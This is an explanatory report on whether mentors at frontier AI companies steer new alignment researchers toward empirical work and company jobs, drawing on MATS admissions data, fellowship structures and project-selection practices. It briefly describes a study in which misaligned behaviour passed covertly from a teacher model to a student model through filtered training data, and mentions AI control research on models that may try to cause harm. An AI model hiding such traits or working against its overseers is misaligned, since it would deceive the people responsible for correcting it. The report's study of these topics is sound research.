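# How mentors at frontier AI companies affect what new alignment researchers work on and where they are hired

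## Mentored fellowships, frontier companies and the claim about influence

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse and security. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, while others work on mathematics and philosophy that they expect to matter once AI systems are far more capable.

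Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a funded programme of about two to six months in which a newcomer (the fellow, or "scholar" in older sources) does research under an established researcher (the mentor). *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) calls mentored programmes the most common route from outside the field into a research role.

Many of the mentors work at frontier companies (the firms that train the most capable AI models), mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies are often called "labs" or "scaling labs" in writing on the subject. A company mentor is an employee of one of these firms who supervises fellows. The claim at issue is that company mentors help fellows get jobs at their companies and, in the process, draw them toward experiments on current models and away from theory and projects that take years.

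### Why newcomers need a mentor

A newcomer can learn to code or write proofs alone, but it is harder to learn which questions deserve three months of work, and a young field has no syllabus for that. When Anthropic invited senior people from other disciplines to a paid residency in November 2026, it wrote that what increasingly matters most in AI research is the ability "to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing". A beginner relies on a mentor for that judgement, and also gets regular criticism, introductions, and someone who can vouch for the result.

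MATS, the best known of the fellowships, compares applying to its mentors with applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison is only partly fair, because a PhD lasts years and a university supervisor seldom works for the company that the student hopes to join next.

### From application to job search

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) can serve as the model case. Applicants first choose one or more of seven tracks, which are broad research categories such as Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance. Those who advance then choose streams within a track. A stream is one mentor, or several mentors who applied jointly and work on a shared agenda.

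MATS does the early screening, which for the Empirical track includes assessments of coding and "research taste", roughly a sense of which experiments are worth running. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a work test, and rank the ones they want. A matching process combines the mentors' and applicants' rankings.

The research phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The fellow and mentor usually choose a project early and then meet for at least an hour a week. A MATS research manager helps with any work that has stalled. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

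After that they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the programme, weighted by time. A match between a newcomer and a mentor at the application stage can therefore determine what the newcomer works on for more than a year.

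Fellows also look for jobs during the program. MATS's research managers give them career advice and help with applications, and one mentor in a Google DeepMind stream offers fellows half an hour a month to talk about careers and skills.

### The programmes and their sizes

- MATS is a non-profit that brings in mentors from many organisations. MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort, the largest to that date, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In the same year MATS moved to three cohorts annually, and when it opened applications for winter 2027 MATS counted 631 alumni.
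- The Anthropic Fellows Program belongs to a single company. Fellows spend four months on empirical questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities, under Anthropic mentors, and Anthropic puts the number who have taken part since early 2025 at more than 200.
- The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a pilot, with OpenAI mentors, that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) did not put a number on the cohort when announcing it.
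- Astra is a five-month fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. It has an empirical stream and one for strategy and governance. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* has no cohort size either, but it does include the expectation that many fellows will join organisations taking part in the programme.
- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, and its projects last three months. For spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 of them.

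Google DeepMind's researchers take part as mentors within MATS, where several of them present a joint list of projects to fellows in London.

These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because MATS's 120 is one cohort, Anthropic's 200 is a running total, and SPAR counts projects, not people. The programmes also overlap. The OpenAI and Anthropic staff on Astra's list of mentors take part through their own companies' fellowships, which the companies run with Constellation, and Anthropic also has a stream inside MATS. A newcomer can therefore reach Anthropic's researchers through at least three programmes.

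A fellowship at a company also differs somewhat from an internship. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for using its models but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic has its fellows work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces. The fellows do research that an outsider could in principle do, and they aim to publish it. Their choice of topic therefore depends less on company secrets or proprietary tools than one might suppose, and more on what the mentor thinks is worth doing.

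### Empirical, theoretical and long-horizon work

Empirical work on current models means running experiments on existing AI models and reporting measured results. A good example is the Anthropic fellows' study of subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, it developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Rigorously filtering the data did not stop this, but the transmission occurred only when both models came from the same base model. Each finding came from training a model and then measuring its behaviour, which a fellow can do many times in four months.

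The main product of theoretical work is a concept, a model or a proof. MATS describes the aim of its Theory track as "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models". In one stream it has offered there, led by Abram Demski, fellows try to work out when one reasoning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. A fellow might spend weeks finding a definition of trust that is neither trivial nor too hard to reason about before trying to prove anything with it. Demski tells applicants that fit is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, since it is hard to check a proof without the mathematics or to see which theorems are useful without the philosophy.

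Long-horizon work is research that isn't expected to produce a presentable result within one fellowship. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency for such projects, which has places for up to 30 people a year and lasts 6 to 24 months. MATS listed building evaluations and safety cases among the problems that often need years of effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular way. To build one for an AI model, researchers would have to decide what could go wrong, devise and run tests for each possibility, and then establish that passing a test means what they think it means. Most of this work is experimental, and none of it fits into twelve weeks.

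Theoretical research and long-horizon research are different categories, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. A safety case is long-horizon and largely empirical. A fellow who proves one modest theorem in a summer has done theoretical work on a short horizon, and MATS expects its theory fellows to finish with something concrete, even if it is only a conceptual write-up. The two do tend to go together. MATS notes that theory typically takes longer to produce results, and it expects many of its theory fellows to continue refining theirs after the programme. But a fellowship could double its theory places without supporting any work that takes three years, or fund three-year experimental projects without supporting any theory.

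Empirical and theoretical work also overlap. MATS's winter 2027 listing, *Find your fit in AI safety research*, has six streams under Theory and more than thirty under Empirical, with four of the six theory streams under both. One of these four, led by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, studies how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct, and its papers often include both a theorem and an experiment. The division between theory and empirical work doesn't match the division between employers either. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, a mentor from Google DeepMind, lists theoretical alignment and formal methods among his areas in his MATS profile.

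### Work that a company can recognise

One more term carries much of the argument. Work is legible to a company if the company's hiring team can easily recognise it, from a short project, as good and relevant. (Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, uses "legible" differently, for safety problems whose importance is plain to company leaders and policymakers.)

The subliminal learning study is unusually easy to judge. A hiring manager can read the result in a minute and see that the fellow knows how to train and test models, and why a firm that trains models on other models' outputs would care. A half-finished definition of trust between reasoning processes may be better thinking, but judging it takes a specialist and perhaps several days. MATS has its Empirical track mentors plan projects that end in a paper, a set of tests or a software tool, and it names the safety teams of frontier companies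 among the intended readers. SPAR tells applicants that finished work is "a strong signal for future opportunities".

How easily a team can judge a candidate also depends on the kind of person it wants. MATS distinguishes three types: Iterators, who run experiments fast; Connectors, who originate research directions; and Amplifiers, who manage or communicate. An Iterator's strengths show up in a twelve-week project, but a Connector's may not show until the research direction has had time to turn out right or wrong.

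### The claim as a chain

Stated in full, the claim about company mentors has four links:

1. Company mentors are numerous, and newcomers want to work with them.
2. Company mentors set their fellows' projects, or at least shape them.
3. The mentors' employers hire people who have done that kind of work.
4. As a result, the field's mix of research shifts toward that kind of work.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. Mentors might choose every project while their employers still hired on general ability. Companies might hire only people with experimental papers while theory grew just as fast elsewhere, with other funding. The claim that the field's mix shifts "as a result" is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what newcomers would have done without the company mentors.

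By Anthropic's own figures, over 35% of fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program later take a job at the company. This conversion rate shows that the fellowship is a route into Anthropic, but not that any fellows changed what they work on.

### Steering, selection and anticipation

The field could end up with more experimenters and fewer theorists in at least three distinct ways. Suppose a mathematician wants to study trust between reasoning processes.

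In one story, the mathematician gets a place with a company mentor, who proposes an experiment on a current model. The experiment goes well, and the mathematician keeps doing experiments after the fellowship. This is an example of steering, in which a mentor changes what a given person works on.

Selection affects who enters the field without changing what any one person does. If the mathematician is rejected and the place goes to an engineer who already wanted to run experiments, the field gains an experimenter and may lose a theorist, even though nobody has changed their mind.

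Another possibility is anticipation, in which people choose work with a later job in mind. The mathematician might look at the job advertisements before applying anywhere, conclude that nobody pays for work on trust, and spend the winter learning to train models. A mentor would then have no influence on the choice, because the mathematician made it before they met.

Papers by fellows with company mentors fit all three explanations equally well, however many of the papers are experimental, so telling the explanations apart takes other evidence. If mentors steer fellows' work, fellows who arrived with similar interests should come to work on different topics depending on who supervised them, and the difference should last after the fellowship ends. If selection explains the pattern, the applications of accepted and rejected candidates should already differ, and the difference should change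 little afterwards. Anticipation should appear even before people apply, including among those whose mentors have no tie to any company or who never had a mentor, and it should rise and fall with the companies' hiring.

The remedies also differ. More theory mentors would address selection by opening places to people like the mathematician, and would spare some of them a push toward experiments. They would do little about anticipation unless someone also created jobs for theorists after the fellowship.

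Some of the shift, if there is one, may have nothing to do with mentors' employers. A twelve-week programme favours projects that can be finished in twelve weeks, whoever supervises them. Funders have their own preferences. Better models have also made experiments more informative than they were a few years ago, which is a good reason to run more of them. Redwood Research is a useful comparison because it is a non-profit that trains no frontier models. It works mainly on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to. For its MATS stream, Redwood looks for "fast empirical iterators and strategists" and assigns projects by default. If its fellows do much the same kind of work as Anthropic's, the mentor's employer explains less than claimed.

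## How mentors and fellows are chosen

The mix of research in a fellowship depends on how mentors and fellows are chosen, before any fellow has a project. If a programme turned away theorists who offered to mentor, or if mentors chose engineers over mathematicians, the field would lose theoretical work through selection alone. MATS has published much about how it makes both choices. The companies' own fellowships use company staff as mentors by design, so MATS is the better place to look for an avoidable preference in selection.

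### Choosing the mentors

MATS calls its selection system a "chain of trust". Its staff choose a panel of advisors, the advisors rate people who want to mentor, the accepted mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. This lets staff rely on other people's judgment in branches of AI safety they can't assess themselves.

MATS chose its first mentors more informally. Ryan Kidd, now its co-executive director, described on the podcast Into AI Safety picking researchers whose writing had been an influence or who were around the same office. That seemed tolerable for a small pilot, but once the programme had 30 participants and money for 60, Kidd began to worry about "steering the field in the wrong direction" and set up the panel.

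For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. They requested 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. Most of the 12 named several fields, so the counts that follow overlap. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and five on alignment evaluations or demonstrations. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason.

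The advisors scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas, and the median applicant had four reviews. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more. It also took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected its sample of advisors might be biased. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisors who specialised in them, including the only one in agent foundations.

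One might expect such a panel to favour control researchers over theorists. MATS's figures allow a rough check, since it sorted both the applicants and the accepted mentors by track. (The breakdown covers 86 of the 87 applicants.)

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% |
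| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| All | 86 | 38 | 44% |

"AI agency" is the nearest of these tracks to theory. It covered agent foundations, value learning, and cooperative AI (how AI systems can work together). The track made up 17% of applicants and 16% of accepted mentors, so there is little evidence of filtering. One more accepted mentor would have put its acceptance rate above the average. Control researchers did well and interpretability researchers did poorly, but most interpretability researchers run experiments too. If the panel's tastes affected the selection, the effect was not a simple preference for experiments over theory.

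These figures may still miss some selection against theoretical work. Agency was a mixed category, and the nine rejected applicants may have been the most theoretical of the fifteen. Theorists who assumed that MATS did not want them would not have applied. The six agency mentors had 10 of the 77 fellows, or 13%, though this partly reflects how many fellows each mentor wanted.

Frontier companies had some say on the panel but were far from controlling it, judging by the advisors whose names are public. After readers complained that they couldn't check the process from totals by field alone, MATS named the ten advisors who agreed to this. Two were company researchers, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who both also mentor for MATS. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregarded any ratings they gave themselves.

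### The funder's experts

MATS's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had more influence on who is on the panel. Kidd described to Into AI Safety trying from the beginning to understand how the funder decided what to support, and then to reproduce its method. To do this, MATS built its panel from the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted or would consult. The funder liked the result and gave MATS more money over time.

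The host, Jacob Haimes, suggested to Kidd that MATS was choosing its mentors entirely according to what brought in funding. "Not at all," Kidd replied, explaining that grant managers at Coefficient Giving had discussed at some length with MATS in its early days which kinds of research they wanted to support, but that MATS had chosen mentors without consulting them for at least two and a half years. Kidd said MATS worked more like a regranter, an organisation that distributes a funder's money at its own discretion, and added that some smaller funders had been more particular about which research their money supported.

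Haimes can have a point even if Kidd is right about this. Coefficient Giving doesn't need to veto mentors if it already trusts the judgement of the people on the panel. The funder and MATS will then both tend to undervalue whatever those experts undervalue, and a theorist who fails to persuade one is unlikely to persuade the other. That is a reason to worry about narrowness, but it is not an effect of mentors' employers, since the same panel could produce the same cohort if every mentor worked at a university.

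MATS also makes deliberate exceptions to the panel's ranking. For a later summer cohort, Kidd said, 275 people applied to mentor and 30 advisors reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. Among the rest, it judged returning mentors by their ratings from fellows and staff, and chose some new mentors because staff thought their research agendas deserved more support. Kidd described much of MATS's history as "boosting marginal agendas". This should help theorists if staff count theory among those agendas.

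### How many mentors work at frontier companies

Anthropic has the largest visible group of mentors. MATS's *Anthropic*, the page for the company's autumn 2026 stream, lists 11 mentors, all Anthropic employees. MATS's *Roger Grosse* lists a twelfth Anthropic researcher, who has a separate stream. Google DeepMind has at least three mentors across the 2026 programmes: Nanda, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, and Victoria Krakovna, who is part of the company's joint stream in London. OpenAI's safety team and Meta's superintelligence group also had streams for autumn 2026.

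These are minimum figures from more than one cohort, but compared with the 100 mentors MATS planned for summer 2026, they suggest that Anthropic supplies roughly one mentor in eight. That is a large share for one employer, though most MATS mentors work elsewhere.

Anthropic's joint stream is in the Empirical track, and Google DeepMind's offers almost entirely experimental projects. No frontier company runs a joint stream in the Theory track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, takes a group of Theory fellows, and individual researchers lead most of the other streams there. Theory also has far fewer streams than Empirical, so applicants who want to do theory have few mentors to choose from and hardly any at a frontier company.

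Joint streams also have an advantage in recruiting because one application reaches several mentors. In the Anthropic stream, all 11 mentors consider each application. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by someone whom MATS admitted for autumn 2026, advises applicants to favour streams with several mentors for this reason. The applicant had about a week to write for nine streams and spent 20 to 25 hours on it. With so little time, an hour spent on a large company stream gives an applicant more chances of being chosen than an hour spent on a theorist who works alone. Any large group of mentors would benefit in the same way, but several of the large groups are from companies.

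### What mentors look for

The Anthropic stream is looking for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly," clearly because its projects consist of running many machine learning experiments to find out which safety techniques work and how they fail.

Google DeepMind's mentors have a longer list of requirements. MATS's *Google DeepMind* says candidates should be able to write clear code quickly, train models and debug the training, and design experiments with sound baselines and statistics. They should also already know the field's vocabulary and open problems. The list doesn't include proofs or mathematical modelling. Candidates needn't be exceptional at everything on it, but they need basic competence in all of it, which is difficult for someone who has spent five years on pure mathematics.

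For the Theory track, MATS wants "serious mathematical maturity" and a willingness to stick with problems where finding the right formal definition is part of the work. It has found strong candidates in mathematics, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. Few people have time to prepare for both sets of mentors, though a gifted person could satisfy both.

A mentor's employer doesn't explain the difference very well. The non-profit Redwood Research also wants people who can run experiments quickly, and MATS describes the ability to run experiments and "iterate quickly on the results" as the essential requirement of its Empirical track, whoever the mentor is. Anthropic stands out for its number of mentors, with about a dozen in one programme who mostly want the same kind of person.

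Nanda has a separate process that tests for speed more directly. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, with about eight continuing to the twelve-week research phase. Kidd also mentioned a work test of around ten hours. Watching someone do research for five weeks must be a better guide than an essay, but it shows only what they can do in five weeks, which suits theorists less well. People who don't continue may still benefit. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)* that five participants in one earlier cohort's exploration phase found other MATS mentors as a result.

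### The admission formula for summer 2026

Until summer 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS then centralized the early stages of review. A language model screened out applications that clearly fell short, and for the Empirical track MATS combined several graded scores into one number. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors.

The details come from an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, in which MATS (2026) reviewed its own admissions data. Some of the analysis's commentary contradicts its tables. For example, the commentary in *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* describes mathematical skill as a strong disadvantage with control and oversight mentors, but the coefficient in the table is slightly positive. The formula, the raw counts of applicants and offers, and one finding that recurred in three cohorts are more reliable than the commentary.

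The formula for the Empirical track was:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding up the scores, MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matched the chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant. The composite score ran from 0 to 4.

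For example, a stream might receive applications from a strong mathematician whose excellent research is all far from machine learning, and from a strong engineer with good research experience in exactly the stream's area.

| | Mathematician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance multiplier | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1 | 4 |
| Software engineering | 1 | 4 |
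| Mathematics | 4 | 2 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |

The mathematician's technical execution is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.6, and the engineer's is 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.6. The composites are then:

- Mathematician: 0.50 × (4 × 0.60) + 0.35 × 1.6 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.21
- Engineer: 0.50 × (3 × 1.0) + 0.35 × 3.6 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.21

The engineer scores a full point higher despite the weaker research record. Most of the gap comes from the relevance multiplier. If the mathematician's research had counted as directly relevant, their composite score would have been 3.01, close to the engineer's. The formula mainly penalised people for changing fields. The same multiplier could have lowered the score of an engineer whose research was all on, say, computer networks.

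An extra point in mathematics by itself raised the composite score by only 0.07, compared with 0.175 for an extra point in machine learning engineering.

MATS used the formula for the Empirical track, not the Theory track, so none of this means that it marked down theorists for wanting to do theory. It makes sense to ask people who will spend the summer training models whether they can do it. For winter 2027, MATS gives its central tests only to Empirical applicants.

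The formula matters more for a mathematician who is undecided between the two tracks, or who sees far more places in one of them. If this person spends the winter learning to train models, raising their machine learning score from 1 to 3 and moving their experience from "distant" to "adjacent", their composite score rises from 2.21 to 3.06. Applicants may well not have known the weights, but they could guess that these skills would help and prepare accordingly, since MATS advises them to improve their machine learning and software engineering. MATS used one formula for the whole Empirical track, so the incentive was the same whether the mentor worked at Anthropic or at a non-profit.

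The applicant in the autumn 2026 account fared differently from the invented mathematician. This applicant had published research only in mathematics and automated planning, listed no machine learning experience on the CV, and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently among the lower scores. Eight of nine streams rejected the applicant, but OpenAI's safety team accepted. An internship in software engineering probably helped, but the applicant believed that the interview came from an essay proposing an experiment, which specified the models to run and how to evaluate the results. One case can't establish how often a good plan for empirical work persuades a mentor to overlook a weak test score and an unusual background, but it fits MATS's invitation to technical researchers without machine learning experience who can show strong reasoning.

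### Who got offers

Of 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 126 received offers. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks the totals down by the tracks that people ticked on the first form:

| Track ticked | Applied | Ranked by at least one stream | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 (6.4%) |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 (5.2%) |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 189 | 126 (5.7%) |

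Applicants could tick several tracks, so the rows overlap. The two groups of offers add up to 143, 17 more than the total number of offers, so at least 17 successful applicants ticked both Empirical and Theory, and at most 19 ticked Theory without Empirical. An offer in the Theory row was also not necessarily for a theory stream, because the row includes anyone who ticked both tracks and then joined a control project.

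With that caution, most of the imbalance between the tracks already existed among applicants. People who ticked Empirical made up 76% of applicants and 85% of those with offers, while those who ticked Theory made up 31% and 29%. At the Empirical group's success rate, the Theory group would have received about 44 offers instead of 36, but the two groups may have differed in strength. The share for Policy and strategy fell more, from 20% of applicants to 13% of those with offers. Admission tilted the cohort somewhat further toward people willing to do experiments.

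The counts can't show how much of that was plain preference and how much was anticipation.

Some fellows also end up with a mentor they didn't especially want. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined their first-choice stream, 26 their second or third choice, and 24 a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The other 18 joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. The 24 began the summer on an agenda that wasn't their favourite, which gives their mentors more scope to change what they work on. Their placement would count as movement away from theory only if they had ranked more theoretical streams higher, and the published totals don't show whether they did.

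### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

For several cohorts, MATS gave applicants a standard industry coding test made by CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they got in and how their mentors rated them during the fellowship. It covers the three cohorts before summer 2026.

Scores on the coding test predicted admission fairly well. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted applicant had the higher score about 70% of the time in two of the cohorts and 78% in the third, where chance would give 50%. Among admitted fellows, however, coding scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, in groups of 57 to 71 people.

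Coding skill may still matter. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and most of them did well on the coding test, so their scores varied less and could explain less of the difference in ratings. Fellows with low scores were probably admitted because they were unusually good at something else, which would also hide a real benefit of coding skill. An applicant who can't program at all would presumably struggle in an empirical stream.

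The result is less consistent with using small differences in coding skill to choose between capable applicants. Some mathematicians with middling coding scores may have lost places to better programmers whom mentors would have rated no higher. If so, MATS could admit more mathematicians to empirical streams without lowering mentors' ratings, though this would not necessarily produce more theoretical work. For winter 2027, MATS still gives a coding assessment to Empirical applicants who reach that stage, and tells them to allow three to five hours for it.

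## How projects are chosen under mentors from frontier companies

Fellows often accept an offer before they have a project. In the larger company streams, the offer settles only which group will supervise the fellow, and the project is chosen in the first week or two. If company mentors influence what newcomers work on, much of that influence probably occurs then.

### The pitch session

Anthropic opens its MATS stream with a "Project Pitch Session", in which mentors describe projects they would like someone to do. Fellows may also pitch projects, and they then have about a week to try out the ones that interest them and see whether they are likely to work before submitting their preferences. According to MATS, each fellow has a project from the second week, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor. Other researchers can join as co-mentors, but MATS says the primary mentor is the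 main decision-maker on the project's key milestones.

Fellows can choose their projects, but mostly from a list that the mentors wrote. They can also propose their own, but unlike a mentor's proposal, a fellow's needs someone else who wants to supervise it. For example, a mathematician who hopes to study trust between reasoning processes can propose this to mentors who work on language models, but one of them would have to spend time on it that could go to their own project.

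The week of trials probably favours experiments too. A fellow can often train a small model in a day or two and see whether an effect appears. A fellow who spends the week looking for the right definition of trust may end it with only a list of definitions that don't work. Good and bad theoretical projects both often begin that way, so the week does little to help the fellow tell them apart.

In an earlier version of the stream, MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and other organisations pitched at the same session. MATS's examples of possible primary mentors included "Buck S", evidently Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, a non-profit. A fellow could therefore join a stream named after two companies and spend the summer working for a non-profit. Measuring company influence by counting the fellows in company streams will misclassify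 some of them.

The Anthropic Fellows Program works in much the same way. Mentors pitch ideas, and Anthropic says fellows "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors". But Anthropic is open about taking only empirical questions, so if a theorist reads the terms and doesn't apply, that is selection by the programme rather than steering by a mentor.

Applicants also choose among broad subjects before hearing any pitches. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the programme now has five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Each has its own projects and criteria for candidates.

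### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's joint stream in London uses a list of proposed projects instead of a pitch session. The mentors share the list shortly before the programme starts, with a primary mentor for each project. Fellows look up the literature, question the mentors and rank the projects they like. The mentors then form teams that satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. MATS publishes 22 sample directions for the stream to show applicants what to expect, and nearly all of them involve building or testing something.

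Mentors differ in how much choice they give fellows over their projects. David Lindner tells applicants in MATS's *David Lindner* that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS". MATS's *Roland S. Zimmermann (GDM stream)* includes the same sentence. Lindner's fellows work in teams of two or three on a project from a predefined list, and Lindner divides the twelve weeks into fast sprints with regular deadlines.

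Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, is more flexible. Phuong plans to propose about five projects, according to MATS's *Mary Phuong*, and fellows criticise and flesh them out before choosing one to own. Phuong will consider a fellow's own proposal if it sounds promising, but warns, "I'd just be less useful as an advisor". A later version of the listing on MATS's site adds that such proposals should align with Phuong's research interests.

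Phuong's warning applies to most fellows, wherever their mentor works. They came for an experienced researcher's judgement, which is best on questions the researcher already thinks about. A fellow who insists on an unrelated idea may keep the stipend and the desk but lose much of the guidance they came for.

Some company mentors instead start by discussing ideas. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic run a stream on shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values. They talk through project ideas with their fellows, according to MATS, and suggest that theory-minded fellows might help formalise shard theory. Neel Nanda has applicants choose their own interpretability problem for the application task, but also publishes a long list of suggestions and is more excited by applications that match it.

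OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its MATS stream. Most fellows join one or two mentors on research already under way, and OpenAI matches fellows with mentors by how much their interests overlap, so a fellow's mentor largely determines their topic. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* doesn't describe a pitch session or a ranking of projects.

OpenAI's list of topics includes many kinds of experiment, as well as conceptual work on three subjects: the model spec (OpenAI's description of how its models should behave), the automation of AI research, and the concentration of power. For the conceptual work, OpenAI will accept strong writing and conceptual analysis in place of experience with machine learning experiments. A philosopher could plausibly do this work, though none of it is agent foundations.

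In the announcement of its own fellowship, OpenAI says it is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work, and it expects a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. OpenAI prefers empirical work but doesn't limit the fellowship to it, as Anthropic does with its programme.

### Mentors outside the companies

Mentors elsewhere mostly don't let fellows choose freely, which makes all this weaker evidence of company influence. Two employers in the table, Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), run experiments but don't train frontier models. A third group, ARC, does theoretical work. The details come from MATS's *Redwood Research*, *UKAISI Red-Team* and *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*.

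| Stream at MATS | Main kind of work | How a fellow gets a project | Can fellows propose their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Empirical | Mentors pitch, fellows try projects and state preferences | Yes, at the pitch session |
| Google DeepMind | Empirical | Fellows rank projects on a list | Depends on the mentor |
| OpenAI | Mostly empirical | Fellows join a mentor's ongoing research | No stated rule |
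| Redwood | Empirical | Mentors assign one by default | Yes, mentors are open to pitches |
| UK AISI | Empirical | Fellows choose from predefined directions | Yes, with no guarantee |
| ARC | Theoretical | Mentor and fellow decide together | Within ARC's research goals |

Redwood's default leaves fellows less choice than Anthropic's procedure does. UK AISI's directions follow the team's current priorities, as the companies' projects do, and its fellows decide how to pursue them. In another stream, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks from the work of a firm called Asymmetric Security, mentors assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom", according to MATS. So mentor-set projects are normal wherever a research team has an agenda and takes on newcomers for three months, not only at frontier companies.

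Theory mentors rely more on discussion, but their fellows' choices are also limited. ARC, a small theoretical non-profit, requires projects to fit its technical agenda and looks for people who might join full-time by September 2027. Evidently, non-profits like ARC can also use a fellowship to recruit for their own line of research.

Theorists don't take much longer to settle on a topic. MATS reports that Abram Demski aims to agree on one by the second week. In a London stream on estimating mathematical quantities without random sampling, fellows try several problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week, according to MATS. That is about a week later than in the Anthropic stream. Some theory streams are looser. Mentors in one on AI welfare, for example, want applicants who already have ideas of their own.

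A mentor's seniority may affect how projects are chosen more than the mentor's employer does. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, written by a participant in the summer 2023 MATS programme, describes some fellows who floundered because they had expected more direction and others who were handed a project and would have liked more freedom. It gives the rough impression that junior mentors tended to want collaborators, while senior mentors with developed agendas tended to want either people to run their experiments or people who could find their own direction. This is one participant's impression of one cohort, but it would explain why two mentors at the same company can run such different streams.

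Google DeepMind also funds fellowships in which company mentors do not set the research topic. The fellows are postdoctoral researchers at universities who can have senior Google DeepMind researchers as mentors, and the company says it "does not direct their research". They already have doctorates and work across AI and science, so they are only loosely comparable to newcomers to alignment.

MATS has also let applicants propose their own research instead of choosing from mentors' agendas, though its *Frequently Asked Questions* said this option was likely to be more selective. Someone with an unusual theoretical idea could therefore apply without fitting it to a mentor's agenda, but would probably have a lower chance of getting in.

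A fellow with a mentor from Redwood or UK AISI instead of Anthropic would most likely still run a mentor-defined experiment on a current model. With an ARC mentor, the fellow would do mentor-defined mathematics. Mentors define the project in each case, so we can learn little about companies' influence from that practice. The subjects mentors offer matter more, and those depend on the mentor's field as well as the mentor's employer.

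### Two projects that became papers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) came out of Anthropic's own fellowship, and its joint first authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were both fellows. For the pilot, Anthropic planned to support 10 to 15 fellows for six months, with project selection and mentor matching in March 2025. It wanted each fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. *Subliminal Learning* was published on 22 July 2025, about four months after matching if Cloud and Le started on the planned schedule.

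Samuel Marks was the only Anthropic employee among the eight authors. Three others were from Truthful AI, an independent research group, one was from the Warsaw University of Technology, and one was Jacob Hilton of ARC, who also mentors theory fellows at MATS. Anthropic funded the fellows and lists both Marks and Owain Evans of Truthful AI as mentors on the project, so the fellows had at least one supervisor from outside the company.

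Neither the author list nor the finished paper shows whether the research question came from a pitch by Marks, from Evans's group or from the fellows. If Marks pitched it, a company mentor set the topic, but if the fellows thought of it, Anthropic mainly gave them the means to pursue it.

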